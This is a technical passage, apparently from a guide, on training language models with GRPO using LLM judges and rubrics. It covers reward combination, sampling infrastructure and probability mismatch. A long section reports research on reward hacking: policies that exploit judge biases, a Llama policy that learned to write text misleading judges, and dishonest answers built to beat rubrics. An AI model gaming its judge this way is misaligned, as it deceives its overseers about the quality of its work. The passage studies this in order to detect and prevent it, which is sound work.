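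Yike Wang and colleagues tested 13 models with up to 8 billion parameters on RewardBench2, where the task is to pick the best of four answers and guessing gives 25%:

| Method | All tasks (%) | Staying on topic (%) | Factual accuracy (%) | Precise instructions (%) | Mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | 17.3 | 19.5 | 16.4 | 12.2 | 21.2 |
| Pairwise comparison | 19.7 | 24.2 | 20.0 | 17.2 | 17.5 |
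| Joint ranking | 21.0 | 27.3 | 19.5 | 18.0 | 19.1 |
| FLIP | 34.5 | 59.6 | 27.9 | 23.3 | 27.2 |

FLIP has by far the highest average score, but nearly all of its success comes from detecting off-topic answers. On the other three tasks, it performs close to chance. The ordinary judges' scores below 25% show that using a small model as a judge without checking it is risky.

In GRPO training of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, FLIP with Qwen3-1.7B raised the average score on five benchmarks from 62.3 to 64.6, while using Qwen3-1.7B as an ordinary judge raised it to 63.5. With Qwen3-4B, FLIP reached 64.9 and the ordinary judge reached 64.1. These gains are modest, but achieving them requires no reference answers or rubrics.

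FLIP doesn't suit requests that the model should refuse or answers too short to reveal the question. A policy could also raise its reward by repeating the prompt in its answer. A more basic problem for the shop is that replies that promise delivery on Thursday and on Friday lead to the same inferred prompt, so the reward doesn't depend on which date is true. When every rollout is on topic, differences in reward may come mostly from how the small model happens to word its guess.

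### Combining a judge with programmatic checks

A program should check everything it can check reliably. For the parcel replies, a program could count the sentences and compare any date with the order record, leaving the judge to assess the tone. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work in which combining verifiable rewards for closed questions with rubrics for open ones did better than using either alone.

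The simplest combination is a weighted sum, but the weights can be misleading. *AdaGuard* (2026) explains that when a trainer adds up several rewards and normalises the total, the one that varies most within the group dominates the update. If half of eight replies pass a check worth 0 or 1, that reward has a standard deviation of 0.53. If the judge's scores have a standard deviation of 0.05, the judge has about a tenth of the influence, even with equal weights. *AdaGuard* and *JudgePanel* (2026), which both train judges rather than policies for general use, avoid this with a variant of GRPO called GDPO. It normalises each reward separately before adding them:

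$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\, \frac{r_{k,i} - \mathrm{mean}(r_{k,1}, \dots, r_{k,G})}{\mathrm{std}(r_{k,1}, \dots, r_{k,G})}$$

where $r_{k,i}$ is the $k$-th reward for rollout $i$. A final normalisation over the batch keeps the size of the updates steady. The weights now mean what they appear to mean, but a judge whose scores differ only through noise gets its full weight as well.

The judge can also add no useful signal. In *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026), the reward combined a test of whether a plan worked with a score for the reasoning behind it. When a prompted judge scored nearly all the reasoning the same, the combined reward ranked the rollouts just as the test alone would have. A trainer should therefore log each reward's spread within groups as well as its average.

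Multiplying suits requirements that a reply must never break. If $c(x, y)$ is 1 when the reply passes every check and 0 otherwise, and $s(x, y)$ is the judge's score, the reward is

$$r(x, y) = c(x, y)\, s(x, y)$$

Multiplying the judge's score by an accuracy check of 0 or 1 gives a charming reply with an invented date 0 instead of 0.9, while an accurate but plain reply keeps its 0.6. If passing the check instead added only 0.2 to the score, the charming reply would win by 0.9 to 0.8. The disadvantage of multiplying is that when every reply in a group fails a check, as can happen early in training, all the rewards are 0 and the judge's scores have no effect. It may therefore be better to begin with a sum or with SFT on the required format. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality* compared adding and multiplying a quality score and a measure of how much each answer differed from the rest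 of its group. Multiplying did better on AlpacaEval and about equally well on two other tests, and there were no weights to tune.

A policy that learns several tasks can have a different reward for each. Feng and colleagues' system, RLAR, uses GPT-5 to choose a reward for every prompt. It writes checking programs for mathematics and code, and can download a reward model for other tasks. Training with RLAR raised Llama-3.1-8B's average score from 37.8 to 41.7, compared with 39.9 when GPT-5 judged every answer. In general conversation, however, RLAR lowered the score from 69.0 to 67.0, while training with GPT-5 as the judge raised it to 71.3. GPT-5 also graded that test, which probably favored the policy trained on its judgments.

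## How models learn to exploit the judge, and what limits it

Suppose the shop's judge slightly overrates replies that call the customer "valued". In some groups, one or two replies will use the word by chance and score a little above the rest, so GRPO makes the word more likely. The judge has the same bias at every step, so training keeps reinforcing the word. After a few hundred steps, this may lead to reward hacking, with every reply full of compliments but none saying when the parcel will arrive.

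Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as a sum:

$$s(x, y) = q(x, y) + b(y) + \epsilon$$

where $q$ is the true quality of the answer, $b$ the effect of the judge's biases and $\epsilon$ random noise. Unlike noise, a bias doesn't cancel over many groups, and GRPO can't tell a rise in $b$ from a rise in $q$.

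Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty rewards and found that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. If a judge accepts wrong answers at rate $\rho^+$ and rejects right ones at rate $\rho^-$, both at random, a right answer's average reward exceeds a wrong one's by

$$1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

If a judge accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones, the gap in average reward between correct and wrong answers is 0.7 instead of 1, so the policy still learns to prefer correct answers, usually more slowly. In one study, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters scored 72% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 76% with correct rewards. An error that the policy can trigger at will does far more damage. In another study, the checker wrongly rewarded answers containing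 the word "python", and accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker.

### How the two scores diverge

Hacking shows up when a second judge, not used in training, scores the same answers. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on medical prompts with rubrics, using GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 both scored the model's answers to the 1,000 HealthBench-Hard prompts. Both scores rose until about step 240, when Claude's peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 points. Claude's score fell more steeply on science prompts, from a peak of 67.5% to about 46% at step 600.

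One judge may be stricter than the other, so a gap between their scores doesn't prove hacking on its own. But a constant difference in strictness can't make one curve fall while the other rises. The independent judge's errors might also change as the policy changes, but the answers themselves had visibly deteriorated. Late in training they consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran on until it hit the length limit. The reward on the training prompts averaged 98% over this period, so a trainer watching only that number would have thought the training was going very well. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found the same rise and fall in 2023 with trained reward models.

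### Wrong verdicts and missing criteria

A policy trained with a rubric can exploit the judge's mistakes in applying the criteria or what the criteria leave out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science prompts, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate gpt-oss-120b as the training judge. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then applied the same rubrics to the same answers.

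Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated the share that all three panel models rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical prompts and from 63% to 75% on science prompts, so by the end most of the policy's new credit was false. With gpt-oss-120b, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited GPT-4o-mini in the same way.

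The false credits fell into three groups of similar size. Suppose one of the shop's criteria is "apologises and says when the customer will hear from the shop again". A judge may give credit for the apology alone, treat "we are looking into it" as an implied promise to write again, or accept a general remark about delivery times because the topic is right. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many such errors as gpt-oss-120b, but the three kinds occurred in nearly the same proportions. Splitting a compound criterion into two should prevent the first kind of error with either judge.

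A better judge can't repair an incomplete rubric. When the panel of three language models used the rubric, it preferred the answers of the medical policy trained with gpt-oss-120b to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On scales from 1 to 7, training had improved completeness by 1.07 points but lowered conciseness by 2.91, relevance by 1.10 and factual correctness by 0.85. The panel's overall verdicts are still those of language models, but such judges tend to favor long answers, so their preference for the shorter originals is more convincing.

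The likely cause is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, while less than 9% depended on the answer being correct or leaving something out. Listing what a good answer should contain is easier than listing every way it could mislead. A policy can therefore raise its score by adding material that looks relevant, even if some of it is false. Mahmoud and colleagues show that these changes happened together, but they don't show that the imbalance caused them.

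### Judges that reason before scoring

Yixin Liu and colleagues trained small Qwen3 judges to imitate gpt-oss-120b, used them to train policies, and scored those policies with gpt-oss-120b. When the judges gave a score directly, most policies eventually got the highest possible score from their training judge, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose and then collapsed. Larger judges led to a higher peak and a later collapse, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent it. Neither did a KL penalty or a rubric for each prompt.

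The scores that gpt-oss-120b gave to policies trained with reasoning judges climbed slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose sharply. These policies seemed to avoid the problem, but when the researchers read 100 answers from one of them, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, they found that it was no longer doing the tasks. It had learned to write text that misleads a judge about what the user wanted and how well the answer provides it. Even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against this pattern, gpt-oss-120b gave the answers high scores.

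The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge not used in training. On the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark, it preferred the Llama policy's answers to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time, which put this small model above Gemini 2.5. Policies that started from two Qwen models scored lower there.

A rising score from an independent judge therefore doesn't prove quality. In this experiment, gpt-oss-120b was also less independent than it looked, because the small judges were trained on its written reasoning and probably shared its weaknesses. When the researchers trained reasoning judges without that reasoning, the policies fooled only their training judge, and the scores gpt-oss-120b gave them fell in the usual way. Using several judges helps less than their number suggests. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges made such similar errors that together they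 were worth about two independent votes.

### Which flaw a policy finds first

A judge can have many flaws, and a policy will exploit only some of them. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, argue that a flaw matters only if the policy produces answers that trigger it and the judge accepts them. They multiply the two rates to get the flaw's exposure:

$$E = N \, p \, a$$

where $N$ is the number of answers per training step, $p$ is the share of them that trigger the flaw, and $a$ is the share of those that the judge accepts. With 256 answers per step, a flaw that appears in 4% of answers and fools the judge 60% of the time earns about 6.1 false rewards per step. One that appears in 0.3% of answers and fools the judge 90% of the time earns only 0.7. The policy should find the more common flaw first, even though the judge is more vulnerable to the other.

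To test this, Lyu and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using a judge that compared its answers with the known solutions. They studied 14 kinds of worthless answer, such as a single bracket or a bare claim to be correct. The model by itself wrote these in only 19 of 174,760 answers, so the researchers first taught it to write them by adding different amounts of each kind to a short round of SFT.

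Their 36 main runs used seven different judges, and the policy exploited a flaw in 12 of the runs. In all 12, the first flaw it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That flaw had the highest acceptance rate in only 6 runs and was the most common in only 2. No flaw with an exposure below about 1.9 took over. In six further runs, the model learned only two kinds of worthless answer, which the researchers chose so that exposure would disagree with either acceptance rate or frequency about which one the policy would exploit. Exposure gave the correct prediction in all six.

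This is good evidence about which flaw comes first, but little evidence about how often hacking begins without the added examples. Three control runs without them showed no hacking in 300 steps. Exposure also describes only the start of training, since in several runs a flaw that the judge accepted more often later replaced the first one.

A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor predictor of whether it would be exploited. Of two related judges, the one with 98% accuracy was exploited in all three of its runs on hard prompts, while the one with 93% accuracy was exploited in only one of three. The more accurate judge happened to accept more of the worthless answers.

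Models learned to exploit the judge in 12 of 21 runs on hard prompts, which the original model had solved once or twice in eight attempts, and in none of the 12 runs on easy ones. When the judge accepts a worthless answer to a hard prompt, that answer may be the only one in its group to get a reward, and its advantage was about 2.6 times as large as on an easy prompt. The hard prompts also came from a different mix of sources, which may explain part of the difference. Still, a weak judge seems to be most dangerous on the prompts where GRPO has the most to gain.

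Xuekang Wang and colleagues studied timing in another way, by building biases into the reward themselves. They trained Qwen3-4B with two copies of a Qwen3.5-27B judge. One scored the answer in the normal way. The other looked for a feature such as self-praise and added 0.5 to the reward when it found it. Because the researchers recorded the two parts separately, they could see when the policy began to chase the bonus. This happened in six of eight settings, at very different times:

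| Training task | Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio early in training | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| Medical questions | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Following instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Following instructions | Particular layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| Medical questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
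| Following instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

The odds ratio compares how common a feature was in good and poor answers during the first 60 steps. A ratio of 1 means it was equally common in both, and a ratio below 1 means it was rarer in good answers. Features associated with good answers became hacks early, presumably because they also became more common as the model improved. A judge's bias towards something that good answers often contain, such as headings, may therefore be more urgent to fix than a bias towards something absurd.

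The damage from the self-praise bonus was easy to miss on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers. The policy trained with the bonus scored 10.5, slightly above the model's 10.3 before training. But on a test of following precise instructions, it scored 23.7%, compared with 31.7% before training and 33.3% after training without the bonus.

### An audit before training

These results suggest the following order of work:

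| Stage | Step | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Measure the exposure of known flaws | A few thousand sampled answers | Flaws that nobody has listed |
| Before training | Attack and repair the criteria | Many model calls for each prompt | Faults that the attacking model can't find |
| During training | Drop some criteria at random | Almost nothing | Anything the rubric doesn't mention |
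| During training | Score checkpoints with an independent judge | An expensive judge for a few hundred answers at a time | Tricks that fool both judges |
| During training | Read early and late answers | Staff time | Plausible errors of fact |
| After the peak | Return to the best checkpoint | The computation spent beyond it | Harm that began before the peak |

The shop could begin by listing suspicious kinds of reply, such as those that are empty, praise themselves, consist of stock phrases or include an invented date. It could then have the judge score each kind as a reply to a few hundred prompts, and sample replies from the starting model to count how often each kind appears. Lyu and colleagues sampled 4,000 answers for each starting model and set of prompts, and their audits took about 12 hours on a small graphics processor. A sample of that size has a 67% chance of missing a flaw that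 appears in one answer in 10,000.

The shop's judge gives graded scores, so instead of whether a flawed reply is accepted, what matters is how far it scores above its group's average. Lyu and colleagues tested a similar measure, which compares how often the judge accepts answers with the flaw to how often it accepts the policy's answers in general. This measure also ranked the first exploited flaw highest in all 12 main runs, and it separated exploited flaws from the rest slightly better than exposure did.

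Blocking a known flaw with a rule is easy but may not delay exploitation for long. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the flaw that the policy had come to exploit in two earlier runs, the policy turned to another, and exploitation began only 10 and 20 steps later. Retraining the judge on its mistakes is more effective. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, it cut the average number of wrongly accepted answers during a GRPO run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judge. But a new search found other strings that the retrained judges accepted between 9% and 31% of the time. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that had tested a defence against this kind of error during training, each on one task or a few models.

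### Attacking the criteria

Criteria written by a language model also need testing. For *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) collected tasks that require a definite conclusion the supplied evidence doesn't support. A model wrote a rubric for each task, and Claude Opus 5 then tried to write a dishonest answer that would score at least as well under that rubric as an honest one. One task was to state the exact probability that a drug prevents an illness, but the evidence included no prevention trials. The rubric gave full marks for "0.0%", on the reasoning that no trials meant no effect. The dishonest answer scored 100 out of 100, while the honest one, which explained that the probability couldn't be determined from the evidence, scored 36.

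Across 150 tasks, such attacks succeeded against 8% of the rubrics written by Claude Opus 5 and 26% of those written by GPT-5.4-mini, with nine other models in between. These percentages depend heavily on the checking model. For the same attacks on one set of 45 rubrics, three versions of the checking model gave success rates of 33%, 67% and 76%. The percentages are therefore more useful for comparing models under one setup than for estimating how many rubrics are unsafe. The shop has the same problem when a customer demands a delivery date and the order record has none, because a criterion such as "states the delivery date" would reward the policy for inventing one.

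*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of attack to repair rubrics. One model writes a bad answer that still meets every criterion, such as one that correctly names Paris as the capital of France and then places it in Asia. A second model confirms the fault. A third revises the rubric, and the system keeps the revision only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewing model approves. This repeats for up to seven rounds. On nine sets of paired answers, the repaired rubrics identified the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in a single pass.

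Haocheng Yang and colleagues then used the rubrics for GRPO on 2,000 prompts. On AlpacaEval, corrected for answer length, Qwen2.5-3B rose from 15.6% to 24.3% with repaired rubrics and to 18.2% with unrepaired ones. Repair made little difference for the stronger Qwen3-4B, which rose from 40.0% to 42.4% with repaired rubrics and to 41.7% with unrepaired ones. Gains that remain after correcting for length are only indirect evidence of less hacking. If the model that confirms the faults makes a mistake, the repair can add a bad criterion to the rubric, so the shop should read the revisions.

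### Dropping criteria at random

The method that gives *Rubric Dropout* its name makes the reward a moving target. At every step, the software leaves out a random share of each rubric's criteria, keeping at least three, and computes the reward from the rest:

$$\tilde r(x, y) = \frac{\sum_j m_j\, w_j\, c_j(x, y)}{\sum_j m_j\, w_j}$$

where $w_j$ and $c_j$ are the weights and results from the ordinary rubric reward, and $m_j$ is 1 if criterion $j$ is in use at this step and 0 otherwise. All the answers in a group face the same criteria, so they remain comparable. The judge still marks the whole rubric in one call, so the method requires no additional judging.

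Leaving out a share $f$ of the criteria doesn't change which answers have an advantage on average, but it makes some advantages less reliable. If $\delta_j$ is the difference between an answer's result on criterion $j$ and the group's average result, the variance that dropout adds to its lead, before GRPO's normalisation, is about

$$f(1-f) \sum_j w_j^2\, \delta_j^2$$

When $f$ is 0.5 and an answer is 1 point ahead of its group, the variance is 0.25 if the whole lead comes from one criterion, and 0.06 if it comes from a quarter of a point on each of four criteria. A trick that satisfies one criterion is therefore reinforced less steadily than an improvement that shows up in several. Minglai Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not a proven explanation.

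For Qwen3-8B, the independent judge gave these scores, where "late" is the average over steps 400 to 600:

| Share of criteria dropped | Medical: peak (%) | Medical: late (%) | Science: peak (%) | Science: late (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout raised the late scores by up to 7 points but hardly changed the peaks. Even with half the criteria dropped, the science score fell 16 points between its peak and step 600. Dropout slows the decline but does not prevent it, so it helps most when the trainer can't check for the peak often. Each result comes from a single training run. Smaller models gained between 0 and 5 points, and dropping 60% of the criteria in the medical run did slightly worse than dropping none.

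Rubrics often contain several versions of the same demand. If three criteria all reward a tidy layout and each is separately dropped with a 50% chance, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. Dropping similar criteria as a block removes the whole demand half the time, and this gave better independent scores on both subjects and at every model size. The opposite approach, which gives more weight to the criteria on which a group's answers differ most, led to a medical score of 27.0% late in training, worse than leaving the rubric unchanged.

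A trainer without a rubric can vary the judge's instructions instead. *AgentTune* (2026) describes agent-training software that picks the wording at random for each call so that the policy can't adapt to one version. Choosing the wording once per group is safer, since two replies to the same prompt may otherwise get different scores only because the judge's instructions differed. Varying the wording also won't remove a bias that the judge has under every version.

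### Checkpoints, samples and the point to stop

The independent judge should come from a different developer than the training judge and should not have helped to train that judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini, but an independent judge scores far fewer answers. If training uses 1,024 rollouts per step, 20 steps need 20,480 judgments. Scoring 300 answers at 20 times the price costs as much as 6,000 training judgments, which adds about 29% to the cost of judging.

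One low score may be chance, so the trainer has to save earlier checkpoints and continue for several more checks before concluding that the peak has passed. In the medical run, going back to step 240 would have kept about 3 points that later training lost. The best stopping point depends on the judge. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, Mahmoud and colleagues' medical policy peaked on HealthBench at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With gpt-oss-120b, it was still improving when training ended.

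Mahmoud and colleagues also found a stopping signal that needs no second judge. They put the rubric $C$ into the policy's instructions, let it write answers, and measured how probable the same answers would have been without the rubric:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x,\, C)}\left[\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, C)}{|y|}\right]$$

This number is normally negative and approaches zero as the policy learns to write the same way without the rubric as with it. In all four main runs, it peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, whereas the training judge's score was highest at or near the end of the run. Calculating it requires ten answers to each of 300 prompts. It can't be used to detect a faulty rubric, because it would also be close to zero for a policy that followed a bad rubric perfectly.

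Reading answers is the best protection against a trick that fools every judge. The misleading pattern in the Llama policy's answers appeared in all 100 that the researchers read, so a person could have found it in a few minutes. The shop should compare answers to the same prompts from early and late checkpoints, especially the highest-scoring ones. It should read about ten from each checkpoint side by side, because an opening that all the late answers have acquired may seem fine in a single answer.

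A language model can do some of this reading. Xuekang Wang and colleagues gave an agent the prompts, answers, rubrics and total rewards from their training runs, but not the separate bonus. The agent compared early and late answers, formed a theory about what had changed and tested it by counting. It detected hacking in all six runs and estimated when it began to within 20 steps on average, though in one run it was off by 82. Two simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed the hacking in three runs. Each run contained only one deliberate bias, so hacking is probably harder to diagnose in real training, where several biases may develop together.

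If the samples show a fault, the shop can add a criterion against it, such as "contains no praise of the customer or of the reply itself", and resume training from a checkpoint where the fault was still rare. Rewards from before and after the rubric change can't be compared, so the independent judge's instructions should stay the same throughout.

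## Running and monitoring the training

SFT runs in a single loop in which the trainer loads a batch of finished examples, computes the loss and updates the parameters. In GRPO, the policy first has to write the answers and a judge has to score them. After every update, the new parameters have to reach the program that writes the answers. A GRPO run therefore needs several programs working together, and a fault in any of them can look like a policy that isn't learning.

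### What happens in one step

Suppose the shop trains on 32 prompts per step, with eight replies to each. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, divide such a step into four phases:

1. The sampling engine writes the 256 replies and saves the probability it gave to each token. This is usually vLLM, an open-source program for running language models fast.
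2. The judge server scores the replies.
3. The trainer turns the scores into advantages, recomputes the token probabilities and updates the parameters.
4. The software copies the new parameters to the sampling engine.

Sampling usually takes the most time, because the engine generates tokens one at a time, while the trainer can process all the tokens of a finished reply at once. Gholipour and colleagues cite measurements in which sampling took from 70% to over 90% of the time in a training step. In their own runs it took 49%, or 58% when the answers contained long reasoning.

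Judging with a rubric can take even longer. If each of ten criteria needs its own call, 256 replies need 2,560 calls per step. In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026), such calls took up most of the training time. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a judge that checks three criteria per call. The text shared by the calls comes first, so the judge's server can process it once and reuse the result. The judge in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) writes only one token per criterion, and the software reads the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

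The programs can share one graphics processor (GPU) or run on separate ones. Lyu and colleagues fitted the trainer, the sampling engine and a small judge onto a single GPU with 96 gigabytes of memory. A Red Hat walkthrough from August 2026 gives the sampling engine 45% of one GPU's memory and leaves the rest for training. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* uses two GPUs for the policy and a third for the judge. Reasoning judges need much more hardware. Yixin Liu and colleagues used four eight-GPU machines for the policy and another four for the judge. In *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), a large judge on its own GPU lengthened a run from 8.8 to 11.7 hours.

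### Waiting for the longest answer

In synchronous training, each phase starts only when the previous one has finished. OpenPipe's trainer ART, for example, blocks sampling while it trains a LoRA adapter, then loads the adapter into vLLM and resumes sampling, according to its page, *Agent Reinforcement Trainer*.

The batch then takes as long as its longest answer. If 255 answers take 20 seconds and one takes two minutes, most of the sampling hardware sits idle for 100 seconds. The problem is much worse for agents, because some runs finish in minutes and others take hours or days.

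Asynchronous training avoids the wait by sampling and training at the same time on separate GPUs. The trainer takes whichever answers are ready, while the sampling engine continues with slightly old parameters. If the policy has had three updates since it wrote an answer, that answer has a lag of three. Some systems load new parameters in the middle of an answer, so its beginning and end come from different versions of the policy.

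More lag leaves less hardware idle, but it also makes the training data less representative of the current policy. *Regularized Score Centering* argues that this mismatch matters most for agents, because a different early action leads to different situations later. The shop's two-sentence replies all take about the same time to generate, so the shop has little to gain from asynchronous training and should start with synchronous training, which is simpler.

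### Why the two engines give different probabilities

Even in synchronous training, the sampling engine and the trainer give the same token slightly different probabilities. Computers round each intermediate result, so the order of additions matters. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) gives an extreme example from a 4-bit number format, in which (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 equals 3 but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) equals 2. The sampling engine and the trainer use different code and split the text into blocks of different shapes, so they add in different orders. Many training setups also run the sampling engine at lower precision to save time. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small rounding difference can send a token to a different expert.

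These differences compound over an answer. If the trainer gives each token of a 1,000-token answer a probability 0.1% higher than the sampling engine does, the whole answer is 2.7 times as likely under the trainer.

They also accumulate over training. Suppose the trainer gives a token a probability of 50%, the sampling engine gives it 52%, and every answer gets a reward of 1, with no comparison within groups, so there is nothing to learn. The token appears in 52% of the samples, so the updates push its probability in the trainer above 50%. The sampling engine then receives the new parameters and again gives the token about 2 points more than the trainer, so the next updates raise the probability again.

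Marek and Ryabinin call this effect drift. Let $p_v$ be the trainer's probability for token $v$ after a given piece of text, $q_v$ the sampling engine's, $u_v = \nabla_\theta \log p_v$ the direction that makes the token more likely, and $A$ the advantage. The average update at that point is

$$\mathbb{E}_q[A\,u_v] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q[A]\;\bar u}_{\text{drift}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}_q(A,\,u_v)}_{\text{signal}}, \qquad \bar u = \sum_v q_v\,u_v$$

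The signal depends on which tokens led to better answers. The drift pulls the trainer towards the sampling engine's probabilities when the average advantage is positive, and away from them when it is negative. The drift is zero when the two engines agree exactly, because then $\bar u = 0$. GRPO makes the advantages in a group average to zero, which reduces the drift but doesn't remove it, because the average over the possible continuations of a partial answer can still be nonzero. For example, it is positive after a correct first step in a mathematics problem.

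SFT doesn't have this problem, even when a completely different model wrote the examples, because the examples are a fixed target. In reinforcement learning, the target is a slightly distorted copy of the model itself, and it changes with every update.

### Truncated importance sampling and score centering

Truncated importance sampling (TIS) multiplies each token's update by the ratio of the two probabilities, up to a cap $C$:

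$$\tilde w_v = \min\left(\frac{p_v}{q_v},\; C\right)$$

The cap $C$ is often 2, so a token with a probability of 1% in the sampling engine and 5% in the trainer has a ratio of 5 but a weight of 2. A few rare tokens could dominate an update without the cap, though some drift remains even when it is used. *AIS* (2026) also argues that no single cap suits a whole run, because the right value changes as the policy becomes more certain.

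GRPO's clipped ratio, by contrast, limits how far the policy moves after generating the answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* recommends using the trainer to compute both probabilities in that ratio, then multiplying the result by the TIS weight. If the software instead uses the sampling engine's probabilities for the old policy, the clipped ratio already includes the mismatch between the engine and the trainer, so it differs from 1 before any update.

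Score centering removes the drift by subtraction. It replaces $u_v$ with

$$\tilde u_v = u_v - \bar u$$

In the example with 50% and 52%, this subtracts exactly the average push that the extra 2 points cause. The correction needs no cap because it doesn't depend on which token the engine sampled. But it requires the sampling engine's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, which would take up about 20 terabytes for 1,024 answers of 32,000 tokens. Marek and Ryabinin instead saved only the 128 most likely tokens at each position and used the trainer's probabilities, rescaled, for the rest. This worked as well as the exact correction, and the runs took within 1% of the usual time.

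A Qwen3 mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters was trained on mathematics with a progressively less precise sampling engine. With 8-bit numbers, training was stable even without a correction. When the engine also stored its memory of earlier tokens in 4-bit floating-point numbers, uncorrected training collapsed within 200 steps, while score centering reached 52% accuracy and truncated importance sampling (TIS) 51%. In the harshest setting, which used integers, score centering reached 30%, TIS 12% and every other method less than 5%. On a smaller model whose sampling engine received new parameters only every 64 steps, combining score centering with TIS or a similar method worked best.

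These conditions were deliberately severe, and under mild ones the best methods performed about equally. Marek and Ryabinin suspect that mild mismatches also cause trouble if a run is long enough. This could explain why earlier reports conflict. They note that *FP8-RL* (2026) found 8-bit sampling stable with token-level weights, while Microsoft's team saw runs diverge at higher precision. For a few hundred steps on short answers, TIS is probably enough.

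Score centering values each token by how well the old policy, which wrote the answers, continued from there. This is a weakness when the current policy has moved far from the old one, because it might continue differently. *Regularized Score Centering* therefore adds a KL penalty towards the old policy. Combined with TIS, this gave the best final scores on all six agent tasks in the paper, including a 14.3% improvement over score centering on AppWorld, a test of using apps.

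A trainer can also reduce the mismatch at its source. *FP8-RL* lists several ways, such as using the 16-bit FP16 format in both engines instead of the less precise BF16, or recording which experts each token used and repeating those choices in training. *Rufus-Air* (2026) repeated the expert choices, and sampled with the first three layers at 16 bits and the rest at 8. Making the two engines match exactly takes a great deal of engineering and slows them down.

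### Settings from published runs

Besides the runs from earlier chapters, the table includes Red Hat's small demonstration, which taught a model to call software tools, and a run from *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026), a study of rubrics. A dash marks a missing value.

| Run | Learning rate | Prompts × answers per step | Steps | KL weight | Weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chaudhry | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 8 × 8 | 300 | 0 | LoRA, rank 64 |
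| Red Hat | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 50 × 4 | 5 rounds | – | LoRA, rank 16 |
| Lyu and colleagues | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 32 × 8 | 300 | 0 | presumably all |
| Minglai Yang and colleagues | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 16 answers per prompt | 600 | – | presumably all |
| Yixin Liu and colleagues | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | batch of 1,024, 8 answers per prompt | up to 1,200 | 0 | presumably all |
| *Many Voices, One Reward* | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 8 answers per prompt | 3 passes | 0.001 | all |

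LoRA needs a learning rate about ten times that of full training, which explains most of the difference in learning rates. Chaudhry's rate is fifty times the lowest rate, but the adapter's scaling constant, $\alpha/r$, was only 0.25, which shrinks the effect of each update. A team that copies the learning rate should also copy this constant.

Batch size depends partly on the number of prompts. Chaudhry had only 100 and used each one about 24 times. Yixin Liu and colleagues had about 117,000, enough for large batches, which also average out more of a judge's noise. *Rufus-Air* reports sampling 4,096 to 8,192 answers per step. A published batch size can be ambiguous, because some authors count prompts and others count answers. Chaudhry could not tell whether Bauer and colleagues' batch of 8 meant prompts or answers.

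Yang and Liu and their colleagues did the long runs in the table to see what happens when training goes on too long. A practical run should stop earlier, when the independent judge's score peaks.

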